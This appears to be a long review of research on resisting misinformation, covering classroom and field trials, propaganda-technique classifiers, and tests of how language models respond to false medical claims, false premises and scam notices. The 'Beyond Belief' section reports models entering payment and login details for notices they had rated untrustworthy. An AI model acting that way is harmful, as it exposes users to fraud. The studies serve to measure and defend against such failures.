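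The checklist was mostly about sources and evidence. It included a question about whether a post was trying to persuade or to grab attention, but it did not cover false dichotomies, scapegoating or any other specific technique. The results therefore show the effect of a general lesson in checking posts, and are only weak evidence for the value of training on specific techniques.

The setting also gave people more help than a real feed would. The introduction warned everyone that some posts might be misinformation, and the posts appeared one per screen, with a button to move on. Wang and colleagues argue that people in such a design know which item they are supposed to judge. Nobody asked participants about manipulation, so their behaviour was spontaneous in that sense, but they had good reason to look for falsehoods.

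### Field tests with new falsehoods

Researchers who want to find out in the field whether people reject new falsehoods must return to them later with true and false claims that the lesson did not cover. Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2024) did this in South Africa in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks*, using fact-checks of individual claims. For six months, Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks every two weeks on WhatsApp. Some received a one-sentence summary of each with a link, and others received a podcast of four to eight minutes. One version of the podcast expressed sympathy for listeners who might believe a rumour because they feared for their families.

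The researchers randomly assigned 8,947 people, of whom 4,541 completed the final survey. It asked how likely two true and two false stories were, none of which Africa Check had covered in that time. People who could earn money in quizzes on the fact-checks got better at telling the true stories from the false ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those whose paid quizzes were about pop culture improved little, apparently because they had followed the fact-checks less closely.

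The improvement came from greater disbelief in the false stories, while belief in the true ones stayed about the same. Better judgement would produce this pattern, but it is hard to be sure with only two stories of each kind. One of the true stories was that COVID-19 spreads through the mouth and nose. Nearly everyone already accepted this, so even someone who had become more suspicious in general might not doubt it.

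This is a small but real case of claim-level training that carried over to new claims. The fact-checks also explained how the checkers reached their verdicts, so people may have picked up some general methods. But if those explanations caused the improvement, the podcasts should have worked better than the one-sentence messages, whose links people opened only about 11% of the time. The improvement came from the messages and the sympathetic podcast, and the ordinary podcasts contributed little. Bowles and colleagues found that people also became more attentive to online content and trusted social media less, either of which could help with an unfamiliar rumour.

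The largest effect comes from classrooms in the Indian state of Bihar, where only about one in ten pupils had their own mobile phone. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) worked with a state agency and enrolled about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Treated pupils attended four 90-minute sessions on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between, while the others took classes in conversational English. At the end, the treated pupils were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true from false information.

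Four months later the researchers questioned 2,059 of the pupils again and added political news, which neither the lessons nor the first survey had covered. Treated pupils were 0.31 standard deviations better at telling true political stories from false ones. On the ladder of transfer, this result shows transfer to a new topic as well as new claims, after a long delay. None of the advertising studies showed comparable transfer. The pupils' parents had also become better at telling true from false.

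The course combined health facts, critical skills, practical tools and discussion of social norms, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the effect. It also lasted six hours in total, compared with 19 seconds on Instagram. Amar and colleagues think the repetition, the classmates and the authority of a teacher all mattered. They point to earlier trials in which a single offline session had no effect. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested an hour of face-to-face training in India, and another trial tested a version of inoculation adapted for offline use.

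A Kenyan field experiment is closer to technique-level training. In *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues sent about 9,000 people a five-day course by text message. One version taught techniques that exploit emotions, another taught misleading forms of reasoning, and a third combined the two. On average, the courses reduced people's stated willingness to share misinformation by 28%, and most of that effect remained about two months later. The emotions course did best overall. It was also at least as effective as the reasoning course against posts that used misleading reasoning, even though it had not covered those techniques.

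That last result resembles those of the European video experiments, where a lesson on one technique sometimes helped with others. People may have learned to recognise manipulation in general, but a lesson that simply made them slower to share would also work on both kinds of post. The 28% figure covers only misinformation and is based on what people said they would share. None of these field studies taught manipulation techniques alone and then measured whether people could tell new false claims from new true ones.

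## Classifiers trained to label techniques, tested on new topics and languages

Experiments on people often leave it unclear which lesson carried over, because a six-hour course, or even a 90-second video, can teach several things at once. Researchers have more control over a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. They choose every example and can hold back a whole topic or language for the test. But most of these tests, like the laboratory tests of prebunking videos, measure how well manipulation techniques are recognised, not how well true claims are separated from false ones.

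### From a list of techniques to a score

Building a technique classifier starts with a list of techniques, and scholars do not agree on one. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, found lists with anything from 7 to 69 entries. They settled on 18 techniques, including loaded language, name-calling, whataboutism, the straw man and the false dichotomy, and counted scapegoating as a kind of causal oversimplification. They kept only techniques that a reader can recognise from the article alone. This makes labelling practical, but it also means that the labels carry no information about truth. (False attribution, which is on the list that Guo and colleagues drew up, would not have qualified.)

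People then have to label the examples. Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators after early trials showed that ordinary annotators rarely recognised propaganda when they agreed with it. The professionals marked the exact words that expressed each technique in 451 articles from 48 news outlets. Two people worked through each article separately, then met with a third to settle the final labels. This took 395 hours and produced 7,485 examples, of which about a third were loaded language and only 15 were straw men.

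The researchers used 293 of the articles to fine-tune BERT, an early language model from Google, and 101 others to test it. Like most researchers in this field, they scored it with F1. If TP is the number of techniques that the classifier correctly finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number it misses, then:

precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a test set contains 20 false dichotomies, and a classifier flags 15 passages, 9 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 45%, and its F1 is 51 out of 100. When the task is to find the exact words, researchers usually give partial credit. If a person marks 40 characters and the classifier marks those 40 plus 20 more, the classifier gets full credit for recall and two thirds for precision.

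There are two ways to combine scores across techniques. Suppose the same classifier also finds 160 of 200 cases of loaded language, with 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 80. Micro-F1 pools the cases from both techniques and gives 78, while macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores and gives 66. A classifier that handles only common techniques can therefore have a respectable micro-F1.

F1 also depends on how common the techniques are in the test set. In the 2019 test, about 24% of sentences contained a technique, so a program that flagged every sentence would have scored 38.6. The best model scored 61.0 at flagging sentences, but only 22.6 when it had to find the exact words and name the technique.

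### How far people agree

Low scores can partly reflect disagreement among the annotators who labelled the data. Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with γ (gamma), which accounts for the position and label of each marked passage. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Before discussion, it was 0.24 for one pair of annotators and 0.28 for the other. Annotators rarely gave the same passage different labels; more often, one of them had missed it. Of the passages that only one annotator had marked, 53% ended up in the final labels.

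Later datasets often measure agreement using a different comparison, so their much higher figures don't necessarily mean that annotators agreed more. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), which reduced the list to 14 techniques, reported an average γ of 0.6 between each annotator's labels and the final labels, which those annotators had helped to produce. On the same comparison, the 2019 annotators ranged from 0.39 to 0.74.

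*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), a study of Indian news about two political events, gives a more useful figure for judging classifiers. It scored annotators against each other with F1, treating one as the classifier, and the average was 63. That average is imprecise because it comes from only 46 passages, but it suggests that a classifier scoring in the 60s on such a task may be about as consistent as a trained person. A much higher score might mean that the classifier had learned the habits of particular annotators.

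*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators had most trouble with techniques that depend on context, such as whataboutism and the straw man. To recognise a straw man, a reader has to know what the opponent really said. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time may not have that information.

### From quiz questions to climate news

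*Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers on a new topic. Its main dataset, Logic, contains 2,449 examples of 13 fallacies, mostly from quiz websites for students. In a typical example, someone meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people love cheese. The separate test set, LogicClimate, contains 1,079 examples from news articles about climate change.

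The researchers also tried to make a model attend to the form of an argument and ignore its subject. Their program replaced repeated phrases with placeholders, so that "Jack is a good athlete" became "A is a B". It then gave the model the masked text and the general form of each fallacy. Technique-level training has a similar aim, which is to teach a model the technique regardless of topic.

| Model | Quiz examples | Climate news | Drop | Climate news, after further training on it |
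|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra, a model similar to BERT | 53.3 | 22.7 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Electra with masked arguments | 58.8 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 29.4 |

Both models lost more than half their score. Masking topic-specific words added 5.5 points on the quiz examples but only 4.5 on climate news, the new topic. If those words had been the main obstacle, masking them should have helped more on climate news.

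The drop seems to exaggerate the failure to transfer, since even training on climate examples improved the models by only one or two points (last column). There were few such examples to learn from, but the climate test also seems much harder in itself. Journalists write differently from quiz authors, and a sentence taken out of an article may lack the context that makes it fallacious.

The mix of fallacies differs too. The "intentional fallacy" makes up 6% of the quiz examples but 26% of the climate ones, and the better model scored only 26 on it even in the quiz. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) shows that this category mixes several techniques, including moving the goalposts and shifting the burden of proof. Weighting the model's quiz scores for each fallacy by the climate proportions gives an average of about 47, compared with about 55 for the quiz proportions. The different mix could therefore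 account for roughly a quarter of the drop.

Every example in both datasets contains a fallacy, so the test cannot measure how often the models would label a sound argument as fallacious. Critics found the same weakness in the YouTube study.

*CoCoLoFa* (2024) does include innocent examples. It consists of news comments, some of them fallacious, that crowd workers wrote with help from a language model. A BERT model trained on these comments scored 86 at detecting fallacies in other comments from the same collection, but only 63 on Reddit comments. A BERT model trained on the Reddit data scored only 68 there, so about 18 of the 23 points lost came from the difficulty of the Reddit comments, and only 5 from training on a different source.

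A drop in score on new material is hard to interpret without a comparison model trained on that material. The CoCoLoFa result is fairly encouraging for technique-level training, but two sets of online comments differ less than quizzes and climate news do. The frequency of each technique also varies with the subject. In the Slavic debates and posts that Piskorski and colleagues studied, appeals to values were more common in documents about abortion, while attempts to cast doubt were frequent in those about the war in Ukraine. A classifier trained on one subject may therefore have seen few examples of the techniques that matter in another.

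### Languages missing from the training data

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. In the 2023 competition, teams had to find 23 techniques in paragraphs from news articles. The training data covered English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, and the test also included Greek, Georgian and Spanish. The articles were about widely discussed subjects such as COVID-19, abortion and migration.

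Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023), in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, trained a single multilingual model on all six training languages and came first in six of the nine languages tested. Its micro-F1 in the training languages ranged from 36.2 in English to 55.0 in Italian and averaged 44.6. In the new languages it scored 26.7 in Greek, 38.0 in Spanish and 45.7 in Georgian, for an average of 36.8. That average is about 8 points lower, but the texts differ between languages, and the Georgian score was higher than the scores for four of the training languages.

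*SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) left one language at a time out of training and tested the model on it. In every case it scored much lower than a model trained on all the languages. Training on other languages teaches the model something, but it does not replace examples in the language itself. Hromadka and colleagues tried translating everything into English and training an English model, but it did worse than the multilingual one, perhaps because translation loses some of the wording that makes a text manipulative.

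They also found that the score depends partly on the threshold they choose. Their model gives each technique a probability, and the technique is labelled only if that probability reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 raised the micro-F1 on their development data from 45.1 to 48.7 without any change to the model. For languages missing from training, the best threshold was lower still, at 0.25, because the model was less confident in them. A drop in F1 on new material can therefore mean that a classifier no longer recognises the techniques, or that it still ranks passages fairly well but rarely reaches the threshold. This is the same distinction as between discrimination and response bias in people.

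In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 38,500 Arabic and English news extracts and social media posts, labelled for 23 techniques. They compared training in one language with training in both. The figures are micro-F1 scores for naming the techniques in each text.

| Training examples | Arabic test | English test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |
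| Arabic only | 56.0 | 27.2 |
| English only | 4.7 | 26.8 |
| Both | 57.5 | 27.2 |
| No model: always name the most common technique | 46.6 | 16.2 |

The Arabic-trained model does as well on English as the model trained on English, so its 28.8-point drop from Arabic to English does not reflect a failure to transfer. The English-trained model drops 22.1 points when tested on Arabic, where it does far worse than the same model with no training.

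Another shift in the threshold may explain this result. Only 28% of the English texts contained a technique, compared with 64% of the Arabic texts, so the English-trained model may have learned to answer "none" too often. The collections also differ in genre, since the Arabic one includes thousands of tweets about the Israeli–Palestinian war. Whatever the cause, fine-tuning a model on techniques in one language can damage its ability to recognise them in another. Training on both languages avoided the problem.

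The trained model's score of 57.5 on Arabic, in the last row, is much less impressive than it looks, because giving every text the same label would score 46.6. The model scored zero on 11 of the 14 techniques with fewer than 20 examples in the Arabic test, and on 10 of the 11 such techniques in the English test. It also scored zero on causal oversimplification, which was less rare, with 40 examples in the English test.

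### Techniques the classifier never saw

A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot name a technique outside that list, so testing transfer to an untaught technique requires a model that can work from a name or a definition. Jin and colleagues tested five models that had received no training on fallacies. The models scored between 8.6 and 13.7, compared with 12.0 for random guessing.

General models have since become much better at this. Kmainasi and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro definitions of the 23 techniques but no labelled examples. On the English test, they scored between 25 and 28, about the same as the Qwen model scored after training on thousands of texts, but the best specialised classifier scored 39. On Arabic, the two general models scored between 22 and 36, well below the 46.6 you would get by always naming the most common technique.

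A few examples in the prompt helped smaller models, but mainly when the examples were in the same language as the test text. With five similar Arabic examples, the untrained Qwen model's score on Arabic rose from 23.8 to 37.6. With five similar English examples, it rose only to 26.8, no better than with five random Arabic examples.

It is also hard to know whether test data is new to a general model. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) points out that the pretraining data for such models may have included the SemEval test data, which would inflate their scores. A low score on an old public test is therefore more informative than a high one.

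### Shortcuts in true/false classifiers

The alternative to labelling techniques is to train a classifier on claims or articles labelled true or false. It can do well on a test from the same collection without learning anything about truth. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) calls this shortcut learning and names sentiment, source and style as typical shortcuts. It examined seven misinformation detectors on 16 datasets, using misleading cues already in the data and others that a language model had added.

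When articles are labelled by publisher, a classifier is likely to use publisher style as a shortcut. ISOT, a widely used collection of more than 44,000 articles, takes its truthful articles from reputable sources and its fake ones from unreliable sources. If every truthful article follows a news agency's house style, a classifier can learn that style, then accept a false report written in it and reject a true report from a small website. Da San Martino and colleagues add that the labels can be wrong, because propaganda outlets sometimes publish objective articles to gain credibility. The simple word-frequency method that distinguished propaganda from mainstream news so accurately may have used such a shortcut.

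Named people can play the same role in collections of political statements such as LIAR, which draws on a single fact-checking organisation. If 80% of a politician's statements in the training data are false, a classifier can be right about 80% of them by labelling them all false. This works on a random test set from the same years, but it fails on new politicians and mislabels every true statement by the original one.

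Modzelewski and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT models trained on true/false labels did worse on unfamiliar datasets than general language models without that training, and they confirmed this on their own data. The result counts against training a small classifier on a particular dataset, but it does not show that technique labels would have worked better. Technique classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, and they too rely on shortcuts. Jin and colleagues suggest that their model did well on personal attacks because it could detect insults, and on appeals to popularity because it could detect numbers and words for majorities.

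A manipulation technique is a kind of shortcut for a classifier that has to judge truth, as is a politician's name or a publisher's style. The case for training classifiers to recognise techniques depends on this shortcut staying useful for longer than the other two.

A classifier may learn this shortcut without any technique labels. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a detector trained only to separate propaganda from other text wrongly flagged 80 of 553 ordinary articles written by the language model Llama 3.1. The flagged articles contained 2.6 rhetorical techniques on average, compared with 2.2 in the rest. The difference is small, but it suggests that heavier rhetoric caused the detector to flag borderline articles.

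### Using techniques to judge truth

Jin and colleagues propose running a fallacy detector before fact-checking to remove fallacious claims and reduce the checkers' workload. But this filter would also remove true claims that rest on a fallacy, and there may be a great many of these. Piskorski and colleagues annotated parliamentary debates on controversial subjects and found a technique in about half of all sentences.

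Treating techniques as one kind of evidence is more promising. ProBel tests this indirectly, as its yes/no labels record whether a text contains propaganda, not whether it is false. A model trained only on the yes/no labels scored 71.1 on the new English test and 59.3 on an older one, a drop of 11.8 points. A model that also learned to name and locate the techniques scored 73.5 and 68.5, a drop of 5.0. However, the second model had also trained on Arabic, so the technique labels may not explain the smaller drop. When Kmainasi and colleagues added technique labels without the Arabic data, the score on the new test was almost the same (71.2 instead of 71.1), and they do not report that model's score on the older test.

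Modzelewski and colleagues more directly tested techniques as evidence of disinformation. Their method, PCoT, uses a general language model in two steps. The model first receives an article, along with definitions of six broad strategies and the techniques in each. It records whether the article uses each strategy and explains why. It then receives the article again with this analysis and decides whether the article is disinformation.

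The researchers tested the method with five models on five datasets. Two of the datasets contain only articles from 2024 or later, which the models could not have seen in training. One of these, MultiDis, covers eight subjects, from health to the war in Ukraine, and its annotators judged each article without knowing how the researchers had rated its source. This removes the simplest form of the publisher shortcut. Across all five datasets, F1 averaged 15% higher with the technique analysis than with competing methods.

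This is the most direct evidence here that knowledge of techniques can help a model judge unfamiliar articles, but a higher F1 does not prove that the model is better at telling disinformation from credible articles. About a third of the articles in the two newer datasets are disinformation. Suppose a model catches 50% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the credible articles, for an F1 of 59. If it only flags articles more readily, with the same d′, it might catch 70% and wrongly flag 22%, which would raise its F1 to 65, an 11% improvement. This is a realistic concern with this method, because its first step has the model look for persuasion strategies in every article, credible or not.

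The definition of disinformation in MultiDis may also favour the method. It covers false or misleading information designed to cause public harm or make a profit. Annotators who had to consider purpose as well as accuracy may have taken manipulative wording as a sign of bad intent. A model that detected such wording would then agree with them more often, even if it was no better at telling which statements were true.

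## How language models respond to false content in different framings

Training a language model to recognise manipulation techniques is useful only if those techniques would otherwise mislead it. Tests on models without this training suggest that obvious rhetoric often makes them less likely to accept a claim. Many of their mistakes involve text with no obvious technique, such as a hospital note or a plainly worded question.

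### False medical claims, with and without fallacies

The largest test is *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (2026), by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the journal's introduction, which appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. (Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, gives nine models and more than a million prompts in its press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, but other accounts agree with the journal.) The models included GPT-4o, small open models and several that developers had tuned for medicine.

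*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* took its false claims from three sources. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also picked 140 public forum posts that spread health rumours, and checked 300 invented clinical scenarios.

A neutral prompt asked the model to look for medically incorrect information. Ten other prompts presented the same claim, each with a different fallacy in the text around it. For instance, the appeal to popularity was a statement that many people supported the claim, and the appeal to authority was a statement that a senior clinician did.

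The table combines figures from Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, and from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*.

| Prompt | Source of the claims | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | All | 32% |
| Neutral | Discharge notes | 46% |
| Neutral | Forum posts | 9% |
| Appeal to popularity | All | About 12% |
| Slippery slope (ignoring the advice will have serious consequences) | All | 34% |
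| Appeal to authority | All | 35% |

Most of the other fallacies also lowered acceptance or made little difference. The appeal to authority raised it by only three percentage points, although Science-Based Medicine at one point calls the increase dramatic. Even this small increase might come from the wording of the question. In the blog's examples, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers it correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject more false claims under the first question and accept more under the second.

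The drop of about 20 points under the appeal to popularity is much larger, but it does not prove better judgement. The published summaries give no acceptance rates for true claims with the same fallacies attached, so the models may have become more suspicious of all claims. All of them recognised more than 80% of the fallacious prompts, but some also wrongly flagged up to 62% of the neutral ones as fallacious. A model with those two rates would have a d′ of only about 0.5 for spotting fallacies. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims because it refused to answer almost everything.

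### Clinical wording and the weight of authority

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that the wording of a claim matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The gap in results between discharge notes and forum posts is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two contained different claims, although Science-Based Medicine describes the posts as the same claims in casual language. The forum rumours were already circulating, so the models had probably seen corrections of many of them in training. Physicians invented the recommendations in the notes, and some were fairly mild, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test. Each recommendation also appeared in a long and otherwise genuine document.

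The invented scenarios were clinical too, and the models accepted few of the false claims in them, so professional wording alone cannot explain the 46%. A fairer test would present the same claim in both styles. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varied the style of patients' questions instead of the style of the claims. It found that a question's framing changed the models' medical answers whether the question used technical or plain language, with no clear difference between the two.

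Other evidence suggests that authority does influence models, but not uniformly. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more prestigious sources moved all four models towards clearly false claims, and the World Health Organization moved them furthest. When the claim was absolutist, prestigious sources had the opposite effect. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed empty but profound-sounding statements to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People trusted the scientist more, whereas the models mostly trusted the spiritual leader more, except when the statements used vocabulary from physics. The models' responses seem to have depended on whether the speaker suited the subject, as a senior clinician endorsing medical advice does.

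If these patterns hold, a lesson on appeals to popularity would teach models something they already do. Appeals to authority would be a better subject, although models would also have to learn which endorsements to trust.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6%. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, the newer GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. The myths are well known, though, so the models could have relied on memory.

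### False premises inside questions

Omar and colleagues asked models to check each claim, but chatbot users often take a false claim for granted and ask about something else. For example, someone who asks how far they should live from a 5G mast assumes that its radiation is harmful. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, collected 2,085 such questions, along with 606 that asked directly about a false claim. Some came from real chatbot conversations and social media, but GPT-4 wrote most of them from 216 false claims found in those two sources.

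The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself one of the 15, graded the answers from 1 (accepts the false claim) to 5 (corrects it fully). On a sample of 70, its grades correlated closely with the average of two human graders' grades (r = 0.92).

When the false claim was a hidden premise, Llama-3.1-70B got the lowest grade for 57% of its answers, GPT-4 for 37.3% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, for 25.8%. All the models did much better when the user asked directly whether the claim was true. (The lowest grade also covers answers that ignored the false claim and helped with the rest of the question, so not all of these answers repeated the falsehood.)

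Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models accept false claims that a question assumes. Guo, Xu and Ritter turned the 216 false claims and 216 matching true ones into multiple-choice questions, and Llama-3.1-70B answered 81.8% correctly. It often identified a claim as false but still built an answer on it. Models did tend to handle a question worse when they were less certain about the claim it assumed.

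Claims from 2025, mostly after the models' training cutoffs, were harder still. Most models got the lowest grade on more than 70% of the questions that assumed these claims were true, and they seldom suggested checking them. The number of 2025 claims must be small, since the whole collection has only 216 claims. This comparison also used only false premises, so a model that questioned every recent event would have scored well.

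To compare framings, the researchers rewrote each false claim in five ways:

- a direct question about whether it is true
- a question that states the claim as fact
- a question that silently assumes it
- a personal or emotional story
- a message with plausible supporting arguments

The models did worst on questions that took a false claim for granted, and about 60% of their answers to these passed on the misinformation. They handled emotional stories and supporting arguments better, even though these gave them more rhetoric to react to. Training models to recognise loaded language or scapegoating would not help with the question about the 5G mast, which uses neither.

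A lesson could teach models to recognise the hidden premise as a manipulation technique, since it works on any topic. Some evidence suggests this would help. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 trained partly on false-premise questions from other subjects, identified and corrected the false claim over 12 percentage points more often than Meta's own version. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

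A simpler remedy was to have the model first decide whether a question contained misinformation and, if so, to add a warning to its prompt. This improved GPT-4's results by 13.4% and did little harm to its answers about true premises. More than half of the answers across the models tested still got one of the two lowest grades.

### What instruction tuning changes

Guo, Xu and Ritter suspect that models accept false premises because their training rewards compliance. Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Han, Jang and colleagues compared four small open models of 7 or 8 billion weights before and after this step in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025).

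They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph that argued for a wrong answer. One asked which state was the first in the United States, and the paragraph argued for Virginia instead of Delaware. The measure counts only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself:

susceptibility = (correct answers that switch to the paragraph's wrong answer) / (all correct answers without the paragraph)

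The paragraph appeared in the same message as the question, in a separate message from the user, or in an earlier reply from the assistant. Before tuning, all four models were most susceptible when it came from the assistant. After tuning, three of the four were most susceptible when it came from the user.

Han and colleagues describe this as a shift from one role to the other, but only Llama-3-8B fits that description well. After tuning, its average susceptibility across the three question sets fell from 63% to 46% for the assistant's paragraph and rose from 54% to 71% for the user's. Tuning made the other three models more susceptible to both, with a larger increase for the user's paragraph.

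Each question came with three versions of the false paragraph, one using logic, one using credible-sounding sources and one using emotion. The next table averages Han and colleagues' results for the four models when the user sent the paragraph in a separate message.

| Type of appeal | Susceptibility before tuning | Susceptibility after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54% | 75% |
| Credibility | 62% | 79% |
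| Emotion | 39% | 69% |

As in the medical study, credibility was more persuasive than emotion. But the base models already resisted emotional appeals best, and instruction tuning removed more than half of that extra resistance. These four models seem to have learned to distrust crude rhetoric from ordinary text and then partly lost that distrust in instruction tuning, whereas Science-Based Medicine suggests that models learn it from safety training.

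The prompt inflated the models' measured susceptibility to false content because it told them to choose the correct answer "based on the document", so a model that chose Virginia was following instructions. When the researchers added that the model should use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's susceptibility on one question set fell by 69%, from about 44% to 14%, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 20%. (The paper's text gives these drops as percentage points, but a rate of 44% cannot fall by 69 points.) The four small models' susceptibility hardly changed.

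### Acting on a notice after distrusting it

When a model answers a question wrongly, the user still decides what to do. Many models can now also send messages or make payments through software tools. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that distrusts a message also refuses to act on it.

The test set contained 196 false notices from mostly fictional organisations, each matched with a genuine one. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, and 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. The model first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to do what the notice required, such as entering an account number and a one-time code on a web page. The tools were simulated, and an action counted as harmful only if the model supplied all the details needed to cause the loss.

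Four of the five models were fairly small open ones: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B from 2024, and Qwen3-14B from 2025. Gemini-3.6-Flash was the only recent commercial model.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no rating | Harmful requests carried out, rating first | The same, for notices rated 3 or lower | Genuine requests carried out, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
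| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

All five models often acted on notices they had just called untrustworthy. How often they did so depended heavily on the type of notice. Gemini refused every false request for payments or login details but carried out 48% of the other harmful requests, even though it rated the credibility of those notices at only 1.7 on average. The four open models carried out 93% to 99% of those other requests. A model cannot check whether a fictional university has moved a deadline, and passing on the news may look harmless. Some models may also have warned the user while carrying out the request, but Kanaan and colleagues did not record this separately.

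Asking for a rating first lowered harmful action by 15 percentage points on average. The reduction was 27 points for notices about payments and login details and 7 points for other notices. The open models still carried out at least 96% of genuine requests after giving a rating, so for them the question seems to have prevented harm with little loss of helpfulness. Because asking reduces harmful action, a test that always asks for a rating will make models look safer than they are in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one.

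### Scam cues and direct requests

The researchers then rewrote 395 messages to make the deception more obvious, adding spelling mistakes, a generic greeting, urgent wording and too many capital letters. The messages included real scam texts and fact-checked claims as well as the researchers' own notices. The claims and requested actions stayed the same. Average credibility fell by 0.96 points on the seven-point scale, but the rate of harmful action fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Even when a model rated the rewritten message 1 or 2 for credibility, it carried out the request 64.6% of the time.

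The models already distrusted most of these messages, with an average rating of about 2.4 before the rewrite. The experiment therefore shows what happens when strong distrust becomes stronger. A lesson that moved a convincing message from 6 to 2 might change behaviour more. But for messages like these, better recognition of crude cues would prevent little harm, and a model's low ratings would give a misleading impression of safety. (Kanaan and colleagues also tested warnings, prebunks and fine-tuning as defences.)

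Changing the user's request had a much larger effect. When the user forwarded the details and asked the model to handle the message as it thought best, harmful action fell to 54% of its earlier level, and for notices rated 3 or lower it fell from 67% to 27%. Much of the original harm therefore came from models obeying a direct request. However, the models also carried out far fewer genuine requests in this version, so they had become less likely to act in general rather than better at choosing when to act.

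## Experiments that brief language models on techniques in the prompt

If the wording of a request can change how a language model treats a false message, a page of advice about manipulation might too. Adding such advice doesn't require retraining the model. Two teams tested this approach in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues found that a list of techniques made a model much better at judging new claims, while Kanaan and colleagues found that examples of misleading content worked no better than a short, plain warning.

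### Five briefings and 280 recent claims

To find events that GPT-4o-mini could not have memorised, Guo and colleagues asked it about 20 news topics. It replied that it had no reliable information on eight, including the Paris Olympics, the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore and Iran's missile attack on Israel, all in 2024. They then used GPT-4o to write 240 false claims about these eight topics and compiled 40 true ones of similar length, mostly from news outlets, official bodies and Wikipedia.

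GPT-4o-mini did not answer as itself. It played 50 simulated American adults, whose profiles came from real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. In each role, it rated how believable all 280 claims were, from 1 to 7, under five conditions:

- no briefing
- an accuracy prompt, which asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge
- a rule that persuasion is not proof of falsehood
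- a technique list, which described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, how common each is in fact-checked claims and which ones tend to appear together
- a full briefing, which contained both the list and the rule

When the prompt included the technique list or the full briefing, the model also had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it. Every rating came from a separate request, so the model had no access to its earlier answers.

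According to the rule, a persuasion strategy shows "HOW a claim is communicated, NOT WHETHER it is true", and accurate reports also cite experts, describe emotional events and contain surprising statistics. But alongside the rule, the text included an instruction to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and it repeated the accuracy prompt's question almost word for word.

### A large gain for GPT-4o-mini

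The table shows the mean-rating gap between true and false claims, and the AUC, for all 280 claims.

| Briefing | True–false gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.666 |
| Rule only | 1.00 | 0.686 |
| Technique list | 1.61 | 0.818 |
| Full briefing | 2.06 | 0.812 |

The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63, whereas greater suspicion of all claims would have lowered both.

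Adding the rule to the technique list widened the gap by 0.45 points but left the AUC about the same. The rule on its own also widened the gap without much change in the AUC. It seems to have made GPT-4o-mini spread its ratings further apart without ranking the claims any better. Ranking improved with the technique list.

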